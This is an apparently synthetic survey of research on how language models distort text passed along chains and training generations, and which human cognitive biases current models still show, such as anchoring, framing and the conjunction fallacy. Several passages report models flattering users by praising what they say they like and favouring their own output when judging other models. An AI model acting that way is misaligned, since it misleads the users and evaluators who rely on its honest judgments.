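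In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a single sentence 50 times in a row. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they soon repeated themselves. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start" indefinitely. Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences. Some sentences still recurred when GPT-4o-mini took turns with the much newer DeepSeek V4 Flash.

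Some of this convergence is a matter of arithmetic. Let X and Y be two probability distributions over starting sentences, and let P hold the probabilities that the model turns any given sentence into any other. Then

KL(XP ‖ YP) ≤ KL(X ‖ Y)

so a round of rephrasing can never make the two sets of sentences easier to tell apart. This is true of any model or person who follows a fixed procedure and sees only the latest version. Convergence alone is therefore no sign of a human-like mind. What we can learn from is where a chain converges, and even that may depend on the start, because a chain can have several separate loops.

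Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed each text through chains of 100 steps, 100 times, using copies of a recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They told each copy to share the important parts of the message with the next AI agent. One message was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, in which they had marked 26 pieces of information. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Quotations, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within one to three steps. These differences come from one article, in which several categories, including place names, had only one example.

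In another test, ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2. After language models passed the texts on, all the scores ended near 4.4, so the hedged texts had become more confident and the confident ones less so. People tend to drop the uncertainty when they pass on a claim, so human chains usually move only toward more confidence.

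A balanced text about data privacy, which presented three viewpoints held by different people, changed in form as well as length. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 viewpoints remained, and the text had often become an analytical framework, sometimes with numbered lists added. Emotional language also weakened, especially expressions of moral anger and similar feelings, even though emotional content usually survives better when people pass things on. This need not contradict the 2023 results, because a summary can keep the nasty cold and drop the indignation about it.

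People rated the final texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

The evidence does not yet show that newer models have replaced human distortions with a bland house style, because Ghafouri and Ferrara used different texts and a different instruction from the 2023 study. Given the earlier text and instruction, Gemini might still turn the man with the bag into a thief.

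### Training a model on its predecessor's text

In all these chains the model stays the same. The process is closer to cultural transmission when developers train each model on text the previous one wrote. Repeating this can cause model collapse, in which rare words and ideas disappear and the output becomes more uniform.

Guo and colleagues treated this process as iterated learning and ran it for ten generations with two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them to create the next generation. Every copy therefore started with the same prior, and changes could pass between generations only through the text.

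Rare sentence constructions lost the most diversity. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. Rare forms such as "wrung" gave way to "wringed" within three generations, while "went" mostly survived. People learning from one another also regularise rare forms first, and a curve from earlier research on people fitted the pattern closely (R² = 0.94).

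Another measure, compositionality (the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms), rose and then fell. In highly compositional text, for instance, two sentences about one person handing something to another would share a structure. In LLaMA-2, compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a chain that started from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to pressure to be easy to learn without any pressure to communicate. They interpret the similar final values as convergence to the model's prior. That may be right, but compositionality was still falling at the end of the first chain, so ten generations did not show where it would settle.

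Filtering changed the outcome only when it selected passages by quality. When the researchers kept a random 70% of passages in each generation, compositionality ended at 0.33, about the same as without a filter. When they kept the 70% that scored best on question answering, internal consistency and summarisation, it ended at 0.48, above the starting value, and the loss of irregular verb forms shrank from 43% to 15%. A larger language model did the scoring, so the passages were not tested against the outside world in the way a wheel is when it is timed on a track.

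Public text does not yet show this kind of narrowing, perhaps because people keep adding to it. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) analysed the abstracts of millions of scientific preprints from 2010 to 2025. Words and punctuation typical of language models became much more common from 2023, but vocabulary grew faster than its earlier trend. The most frequent words also changed more from year to year.

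### What a filter leaves in place

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a general account of how such filters interact with a model's biases. They divide each generation into three phases. In the imitation phase, a model learns from its predecessor's data. In the interaction phase, it applies what it has learned to a task, and feedback rules out hypotheses that fail. In the transmission phase, it produces data for the next generation.

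Their learners pass on data from the single hypothesis they find most probable. In the long run, according to their main result, the chain settles on

h* = argmax P₀(h), over all h in H_eff

where P₀(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, and H_eff is the set of hypotheses that survive the interaction phase. More precisely, the end point may be a local maximum, which is a hypothesis more probable than its neighbours but not necessarily the most probable of all. Without the interaction phase, a hypothesis that starts out only slightly ahead can end up with all the probability.

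We should treat this as a tendency, not a law. For example, the villagers who always chose the most probable belief about the berry never settled on one. Ren and colleagues say that practical systems only roughly satisfy their assumptions.

They tested the account with a puzzle in which some objects turn on a light. Each model inferred a rule from examples and used it to write new examples for the next copy of the model. To plant a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction is irrelevant to whether the screen affects the light, but when the examples gave little information about the true rule, the models became practically certain that the screen did not turn on the light at five of the six strengths of bias tested. More informative examples slowed the drift.

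Another experiment began with eight examples that fitted two rules equally well. The rules differed only in the role of the screen. The researchers compared chains that only copied, chains in which each model checked its own rule against the eight examples, and chains in which an external program did the checking. The table gives the average number of examples that the final rule explained and, in brackets, how often it contained the planted bias.

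| Model | Copying only | Self-check | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 4.8 (70%) | 7.0 (40%) | 7.7 (80%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 5.6 (80%) | 6.6 (95%) | 7.4 (100%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 (90%) | 7.0 (60%) | 7.5 (90%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5.5 (20%) | not available | 6.5 (30%) |

The external program made the rules more accurate in every model, but the planted bias was at least as common as in chains that only copied. The biased rule explained all eight examples, so the program did not reject it. Ren and colleagues counted the bias as desirable in this experiment, but an unwanted bias that fit the examples could pass the same check.

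They also tested a more realistic training method, in which Llama-2-7B wrote several replies to each request and another language model ranked them for helpfulness. Training then made the best reply more likely and the worst less likely. Over repeated rounds, the replies grew much longer than under ordinary RLHF. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth with little loss of helpfulness, but a stricter demand for brevity made the replies less helpful. The length bias may not have come from Llama-2-7B's prior, because a ranking model that ranked long answers higher would have the same effect.

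### Conventions in groups of models

Chains have one sender and one receiver at each step. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, instead put 24 copies of a model into a group and paired them at random. Both members of a pair chose a letter from the same list, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they did not. Each copy's prompt included a record of its own last five rounds but never mentioned a wider group.

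With all four models tested, the whole group came to share a convention, within about 15 rounds for three of them. Some letters became the convention far more often than others, although the letters were arbitrary and each should have been chosen about equally often. The letters chosen most often differed between models.

The researchers traced how this happened in Llama-3.1-70B by limiting the choice to two letters, Q and M. Copies with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. They almost always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The second choice was still balanced, with 48.7% picking M, but the share rose to 56.3% on the third.

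The imbalance arose because swapping the letters in a copy's history changed how it chose. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time, instead of the 85% expected if it treated the letters alike. As a result, more matches were on M, and each match reinforced that choice.

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because agents tested alone, without a memory, do not show it. However, each agent has the tendency that produces the bias. A researcher could find this tendency in a single agent by giving it the right history, but would have to watch the group to know which history to try. Tests of single answers to neutral prompts can miss biases of this kind.

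The researchers also tested how hard each convention was to overturn by adding agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In Llama-3.1-70B, groups that had settled on Q drifted back to M without any such agents.

### Human attractors or machine attractors?

The theory of iterated learning predicts that a chain of learners will reveal their prior. A language model gets most of its equivalent of a prior from human text, so a chain of models might converge on what people already believe. Perez and colleagues avoid the word "prior" for models because they doubt that models have priors in the sense that people do.

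A learner can reach a human pattern without copying it, so agreement with people does not show that a model copied them. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on words for quantities, using 300 generations of ten small neural networks. "At least three students passed" stays true if more students pass, while "an even number of students passed" may not. Simple quantity words in human languages are nearly always consistent in this way, a property linguists call monotonicity. The networks started from random meanings and drifted towards monotone ones, although nobody had trained them on human language. Such meanings are apparently easier for both people and networks to learn.

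The same doubt applies to reasoning errors. People often judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic, and so do language models. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) shows that imitating human text is enough to produce this effect, without any specifically human mechanism. It does not establish whether the models copy people's faulty inferences directly. It is also unclear whether direct copying explains the close match between models and people in the loss of irregular verbs.

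Differences between models are easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 shortened texts where GPT-4o-mini lengthened them, and groups of different models favoured different letters. These models learned from broadly similar human writing, so a single human attractor cannot explain where they all ended up. Differences in the training text, later training or the architecture must have contributed.

Direct comparisons with people also suggest that some preferences are specific to models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. On average, the models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than people did. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that when models repeatedly pass text to one another, the text gradually adapts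 to their preferences rather than people's.

Instruction tuning and training on human ratings might cause some of these preferences. When Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after such training, the attractor for length had moved towards shorter texts and the one for difficulty towards harder texts. The attractor for toxicity grew stronger but barely moved. The models already drifted towards polite text before this training, possibly because developers had cleaned the pretraining text.

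The origin of the content biases found in 2023 is the hardest to determine. People and ChatGPT share these biases, as we would expect if ChatGPT had copied them from people. A decisive test would need a model that had never seen human writing, like the one in the experiment on quantity words, but such a model could not read the stories.

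## Which human biases do current models still show?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield found content biases in a January 2023 version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has replaced that version many times since, and newer models often avoid the errors of older ones. Any list of biases in language models therefore needs a date and the names of the models.

### From GPT-3 to a benchmark of 30 biases

Binz and Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3 fell for the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman had made famous forty years earlier. The problem describes a woman who fits the stereotype of a feminist, then asks how likely it is that she is a bank teller, and how likely it is that she is a bank teller and a feminist. People usually rate the combination as more likely. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

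P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Psychologists call a violation of this rule the conjunction fallacy.

In the same year, Hagendorff and colleagues gave several models short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 pence for the ball, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. GPT-3 made intuitive errors like this one, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them, according to the survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024).

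Other biases remained. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models in 2024 and found each of 30 biases in at least some of them. They chose the biases from a chart of 188, keeping the testable ones discussed in the most management publications. For each bias, they wrote a pair of templates, such as the budget question with and without the 87%. GPT-4o then filled in the templates with details from 200 management scenarios. Five variants for each combination of bias and scenario gave 30,000 tests. The researchers checked 300 of them by hand and found flaws in three.

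In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) similarly tested 45 models for eight biases, using 2.8 million responses. The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. Such percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that answered at random would also pick the biased option some of the time.

### How quickly findings expire

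In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they divided the effect in each model by the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as before and 0 means there is none. They then fitted a trend to these ratios over release dates and took its value at 30 September 2026.

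A finding counts as expired if the trend has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. For example, if a paper reported that a cue moved answers by 50 percentage points, the finding expires when the trend reaches 10 points. A finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some models.

By this rule, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired. Another 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) persisted and three (6%) had grown stronger. Most findings had weakened or expired within 15 months of publication.

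Most of the expired findings concern failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references, but two are closer to biases. Newer models rarely abandon a correct answer because a user challenges it, and they no longer prefer abstracts written by AI. The trend for abstracts has even reversed, which casts doubt on how far the preference for machine-written text that Laurito and colleagues found in 2025 still holds.

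The weakened findings include social biases and models' tendency to favour longer answers when they judge other models' work. The findings that persist mostly concern preferences and judgment. Three have grown stronger: models acting as judges favour their own output, models' praise follows what the user likes, and models asked for random numbers pick some far more often than others. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a separate study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models are no less prone to favour their own output, and can be more so.

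Current models still show sycophancy, but its form has changed. A model is likely to keep a correct answer to a sum when the user disputes it, but to praise a poem more if the user says they love it.

These percentages come from a sample of famous findings, few of which are cognitive biases in the sense of departures from logic or probability. Developers read widely cited papers and can train models against the failures reported in them, so less well-known errors might last longer.

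Journals add a further delay. One of the 40 publications audited in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) appeared three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 article whose conclusions about generative AI in general were based on tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Beliefs and preferences

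Questions about belief concern what is true or likely, while questions about preference concern what someone wants. If a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half, and any other answer is wrong. But someone who prefers £50 for certain to a coin toss for £110 may just dislike risk, even though they give up £5 on average.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models, in different versions and sizes, on questions about preferences and beliefs. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers to preference questions became more like people's. The large advanced models often gave rational answers to belief questions.

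This divergence makes any single bias score misleading. A model could move towards human attitudes to risk and away from human mistakes about coins, yet keep the same average score. The divergence also raises the question of whether a human-like preference is an error at all.

Some preferences do conflict with a norm, such as the norm that rewording the same options should not change which one people choose. In Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Either choice is defensible. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% chose it when the experimenters described it as a programme in which 400 people would die.

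In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) ran this and other classic tests on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. Jev makes fast decisions for other software, so it returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. The researchers collected 41,500 responses in autumn 2026.

Jev chose the certain option in all 500 responses when the outcomes were described as gains, and in 97% when they were described as losses. Measured by choices, as in the human experiment, the framing effect had almost vanished. Jev's probabilities changed much more. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points on average, though usually not enough to change the choice. In a rewritten version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points.

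The results were similar for the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses. But when the scenario mentioned earlier spending, the probability of investing rose from 1% to about 6.5% in the original problem and from 0% to about 9% in a rewritten one. A test that records only choices would miss these shifts, which could change the decision in a closer case.

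### Anchors, outcomes and base rates in recent models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested some of the newest models in this literature, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

For anchoring, Jhang used 50 factual questions with numerical answers. Before each question, the model saw a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index compares the resulting estimates on a logarithmic scale:

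index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.95. Since the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, its estimates were typically more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one. gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.04, a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small averages.

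Anchoring is hard to test with questions whose answers a model has memorised, such as the height of a mountain, because even a model that is prone to anchoring when unsure can recall the answer. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the true answer to so many questions that Jhang dropped both from the formal anchoring test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the formal test and showed no reliable anchoring effect.

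Models still show some anchoring when the answer is a matter of judgment. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the total from a roll of two dice, then asked for a shoplifter's sentence of between three and nine months. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. This difference of 0.3 months compares with 2.5 months in an experiment with legal professionals, although the case and answer scale differed. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Lou and Sun, in which the stronger GPT models anchored even when the prompt told them to ignore the number.

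Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that one would have expected it. Jhang described 90 everyday situations to models and asked how likely a certain outcome was. In another condition, Jhang also told the models that the outcome had happened, but asked them to ignore this and judge from the situation alone. People in such experiments give higher probabilities once they know the outcome, but GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower ones. After allowing for sampling error, the drop was at least 1.2 points in GPT-6.1-Sol and 1.8 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

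Overcorrection is a possible explanation. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers rose by 3.9 points. However, the situations came from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training.

Base-rate neglect means failing to account for how common something is to begin with. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, while 990 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being ill, or 8.3%. People often give answers much closer to 90%.

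All the models in Jhang's study, including the small Qwen3-8B, came close to the correct answers on 40 problems of this type that stated the numbers in a structured form. When Jhang put the numbers into short stories, Qwen3-8B missed the correct answer by 30 points on average, and the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini by 11. This pilot had only four stories and did not include the newest models, but it suggests that a model can apply Bayes' rule to structured numbers and still fail to recognise the same problem in prose.

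Jhang mainly tested whether it helps to ask a model for five weighted estimates and average them, since the average of several guesses by one person is often better than a single guess. The results were inconsistent. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Asking for five estimates also increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 points on a much simpler task, in which the prompt said that an event had happened and asked how likely it was.

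### Linda in disguise

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to judge the probability of political events, alone and in combination, as human participants had already done. According to Jhang's summary of the study, GPT-5 broke the rules for combining probabilities in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

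The remaining errors were milder than many human ones. People sometimes commit a double fallacy, rating a combination of two events as more likely than either event alone, whereas GPT-5 only ever rated a combination as more likely than one of the two. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite also added up to almost exactly 100%, as they should, while people's often did not.

Imannezhad and colleagues point out that an early theory of human judgment, based on the mathematics of quantum physics, predicts this pattern. In that theory, people consider the more likely event first and then judge the other event given the first, so the combination can never seem more probable than the more likely event. The pattern would also fit a cruder process in which a model sometimes averages the two probabilities. Averaging would put the combination of an 80% event and a 20% event at 50%, which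 is above the probability of the less likely event but below that of the more likely one.

The original Linda problem is a poor test of current models. Textbooks, lectures and popular books have repeated it for decades, usually to explain why the intuitive answer is wrong. A model can therefore answer correctly by imitating this text, even if it doesn't apply the conjunction rule to other problems.

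Imperatrice and colleagues tested this by giving Jev both the famous problem and an adapted one. In each, Jev had to choose whether it is more probable that a person has a certain occupation or that the person has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. The description of the person doesn't affect which answer is correct. If 20 of 1,000 people who fit the description have the occupation, and 19 of those 20 are activists, the occupation alone is still more probable, at 20 in 1,000 compared with 19 in 1,000.

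All 500 of Jev's responses to the famous version were correct, and all 500 to the adapted version were incorrect. Random error cannot produce such a result. When the correct answer came first, its probability averaged 94% in the famous version and 3% in the adapted one. Jev's stated confidence in its wrong answers was about 95%.

The researchers then collected 15,000 responses to 30 conjunction problems, and Jev broke the rule in 54% of the responses. Accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers. Memorisation is the most natural explanation for Jev's success on the famous version, although we cannot rule out another difference in wording. However, Jev did solve rewritten versions of three verbal puzzles with tempting wrong answers, getting each one right 500 times out of 500.

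Models that write text may do better. Jhang wrote 20 new character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, a 34-year-old who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and records every bird species he sees. GPT-6.1-Sol put the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2%. To be consistent, it would have to put the chance that he drives a long-haul truck at 2% or higher.

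Each statement went to the model in a separate request, so it could not compare its answers. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the higher of two reasoning settings, rated the combination as less likely than its unlikely part on average. They therefore passed this disguised version overall, though they may still have failed in individual cases. Asking about all the statements in one request further lowered the ratings of the combinations relative to their parts, by 2.3 to 3.4 points in GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

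The resemblance to a stereotype seems to cause at least some of the errors. Jhang cites an experiment by Chadimová and colleagues (2024) in which models violated the rule less often when meaningless codes replaced the suggestive words in a modified Linda problem.

### The order of the answers

Many tests offer a fixed list of options, and models are sensitive to its order. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) measured this in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, though all three models date from 2024.

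On opinion questions, each model picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the models compared two texts, the order of the texts decided the outcome in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

Order effects can look like other biases or hide them. In one test by Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev chose between a programme that eliminated one risk completely and an equally expensive one that prevented more harm overall. People tend to overvalue complete elimination. Jev chose the better programme 65.6% of the time with one order of the options and 99.6% with the other, so a study that used only the second order would have reported no bias.

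Huang and colleagues also tried prompts that warn against a bias. These warnings made the models' choices depend much less on an option's position, but slightly strengthened the effects of anchors, sunk costs and similar triggers. Bini and colleagues, however, found that asking models to decide rationally reduced their biases. The two groups used different models, tasks and instructions, so both results may be right.

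Changing the models' internal activity worked better than warnings. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, and found patterns in the internal activity of Llama and Qwen that distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Subtracting these patterns as the models answered reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. In Qwen, however, suppressing the judgment biases lowered scores on ability tests by up to 19 points.

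### When the norm itself is in dispute

Cao and colleagues (2019) found that people used the fact that most pilots are men to estimate who was likely to be a pilot, then condemned someone else for reasoning the same way about doctors. They called this Bayesian hypocrisy. Vitali and Banaji repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026). Both models were well over a year old when the paper appeared in September 2026.

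In the main experiment, a model was first told that a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated who was the pilot, then updated the estimate after being told that one of them had recently spoken to air traffic control. After unrelated trivia questions, it read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness.

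Both models used the difference in base rates in their own estimates. They rated Person X more harshly than people did. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness in all 840 sessions.

Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models have inherited the human inconsistency in amplified form, but another of their experiments gives reason to doubt this. When asked what percentage of nurses perform surgery, the models answered 0% in at least 99% of trials. If no nurses perform surgery, any man or woman who has performed it must be a doctor, and Person X is wrong. The low accuracy ratings the models gave Person X are then consistent with their own answers. The charge of inconsistency fits people better, because they tended to say that some nurses do perform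 surgery.

The charge is stronger for other occupations. Many people who pour concrete are not construction workers, so knowing the sex of someone who has poured concrete helps predict whether it is their job. The models still gave Person X very low ratings in this case, while people's ratings were not clearly negative. But in those sessions the models had only said whether the man was more, equally or less likely than the woman to have the job, without estimating probabilities. Low ratings would contradict a model's own answer only if it had chosen "more likely". And someone can consistently believe that a generalisation about men and women is accurate and that applying it to an individual is unfair, because the second belief is not about probability.

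It is also unclear when a preference for the status quo counts as a bias. Keeping a current arrangement is often sensible, because change can be expensive or disruptive and the arrangement may exist for a good reason. Jhang therefore told the models that the current option had been assigned at random and that switching was free, and found no confirmed effect in any of them. Malberg and colleagues had found that the models they tested preferred change on average, the opposite of the human tendency, while a 2023 study by Horton and colleagues had found a preference for the status quo. The bias may depend more on how the prompt describes the current option than on the model.

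### Where each bias stands

In the table, "gone" means the newest models in these studies show little or none of the bias on the tests so far. "Reversed" means they err in the opposite direction from people or earlier models. Several entries are based on a single study.

| Bias | Status in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answers to short puzzles | Gone | Jev solved all nine puzzles every time, including three rewritten ones |
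| Base-rate neglect with clearly stated numbers | Gone | Near-perfect answers from all of Jhang's models; larger errors by small or older models when the numbers were in a story |
| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | Gone | Expired in the study by Queen and Zou |
| Conjunction fallacy | Weakened | 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments, against 58.5% of people's; Jev still violated the rule in 54% of responses |
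| Anchoring on irrelevant numbers | Weakened | Small in GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, very strong in Qwen3-8B |
| Framing and sunk costs | Weakened | Jev's choices hardly changed, but its probabilities did |
| Social biases; favouring longer answers as a judge | Weakened | Queen and Zou |
| Sensitivity to the order of options | Present | Strong in three models from 2024 and in some of Jev's answers |
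| Favouring one's own output as a judge | Present, growing | Queen and Zou; Tech Times |
| Praise that follows the user's preference | Present, growing | Queen and Zou |
| Uneven choice of "random" numbers | Present, growing | Queen and Zou |
| Hindsight bias | Reversed | Slightly lower probabilities after an instruction to set the outcome aside |
| Preference for AI-written abstracts | Reversed | Queen and Zou |
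| Status quo bias | Disputed | Studies found opposite directions, or no clear effect |
| Human-like attitudes to risk and other preferences | Disputed | More human-like in larger models, according to Bini and colleagues, but not clearly errors |
| Bayesian hypocrisy | Disputed | Harsh ratings from two older models, which partly agree with the models' own figures |

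## Do the biases come from human text or from human ratings?

Testing a finished model can show that it has a bias, but not which stage of training caused it. To find out, researchers compare versions of the model from before and after a given stage, or change the data in one stage and keep the rest of training the same.

### Biases that appear after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned or RLHF-trained versions on three biases.

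The decoy effect is a change in preference between two products when an inferior third option is available. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and is rated 60. A third phone, also rated 60 but priced at $438, is clearly a worse buy than the second, yet adding it makes people more likely to choose the second.

The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue sure things. People tend to prefer a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Either preference is reasonable alone. But the second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who weighs prizes by their probabilities should pick the same prize both times.

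Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. People often accept it anyway because the conclusion is true. The score here is how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when going by believability gives the right answer than when the argument is about made-up things, such as "zints".

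| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, with RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

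The decoy results were less consistent. In Flan-T5, for example, the score was 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product and −0.18 when it favoured the more expensive one. Flan-T5 chose the expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could only make it choose that product less often.

These scores suggest that tuning creates the biases, but a pretrained model can also score near zero because it barely responds to the content of the question. In the decoy test, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the products were. Adding a few unrelated questions with answers to the prompt, to demonstrate the format, raised the pretrained Mistral-7B's certainty effect from 0.03 to 0.31. That is about the same as in the tuned version, so the tendency was probably present before tuning. The other pretrained models still scored low when given examples.

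The evidence about RLHF is more limited. It comes from one pair of GPT-3.5 models, and OpenAI published too little about them to rule out differences between the two other than RLHF.

### Swapping the instruction data

In a 2025 study, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction data. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data and recipes. Tuning had also moved some biases in opposite directions in the two models. On valid arguments, for instance, belief bias went from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo.

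They first checked how much the bias scores depend on chance. They tuned each model on its own instruction data three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. Some scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averages over the three seeds were steadier, and their correlation with the original tuned models' scores was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

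Next, they swapped the two models' instruction data, which they call cross-tuning. They tuned OLMo on T5's data, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks called Flan, and T5 on OLMo's data, a set of conversations called Tulu-2. With three seeds for each combination of model and dataset, they had 12 tuned models. They described each model by a bias vector, a list of its scores on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Models tuned on the same data should have similar vectors if the instruction data caused the biases, and models with the same starting point should have similar vectors if pretraining did.

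One of their measures of similarity is the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all models. It is 1 for tight, distant groups and about 0 when the grouping means nothing. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that looked for two groups without knowing how anyone had trained the models also reached 0.104. Most of the swapped models kept the direction of their pretrained model's bias in the certainty effect and in belief bias on valid arguments.

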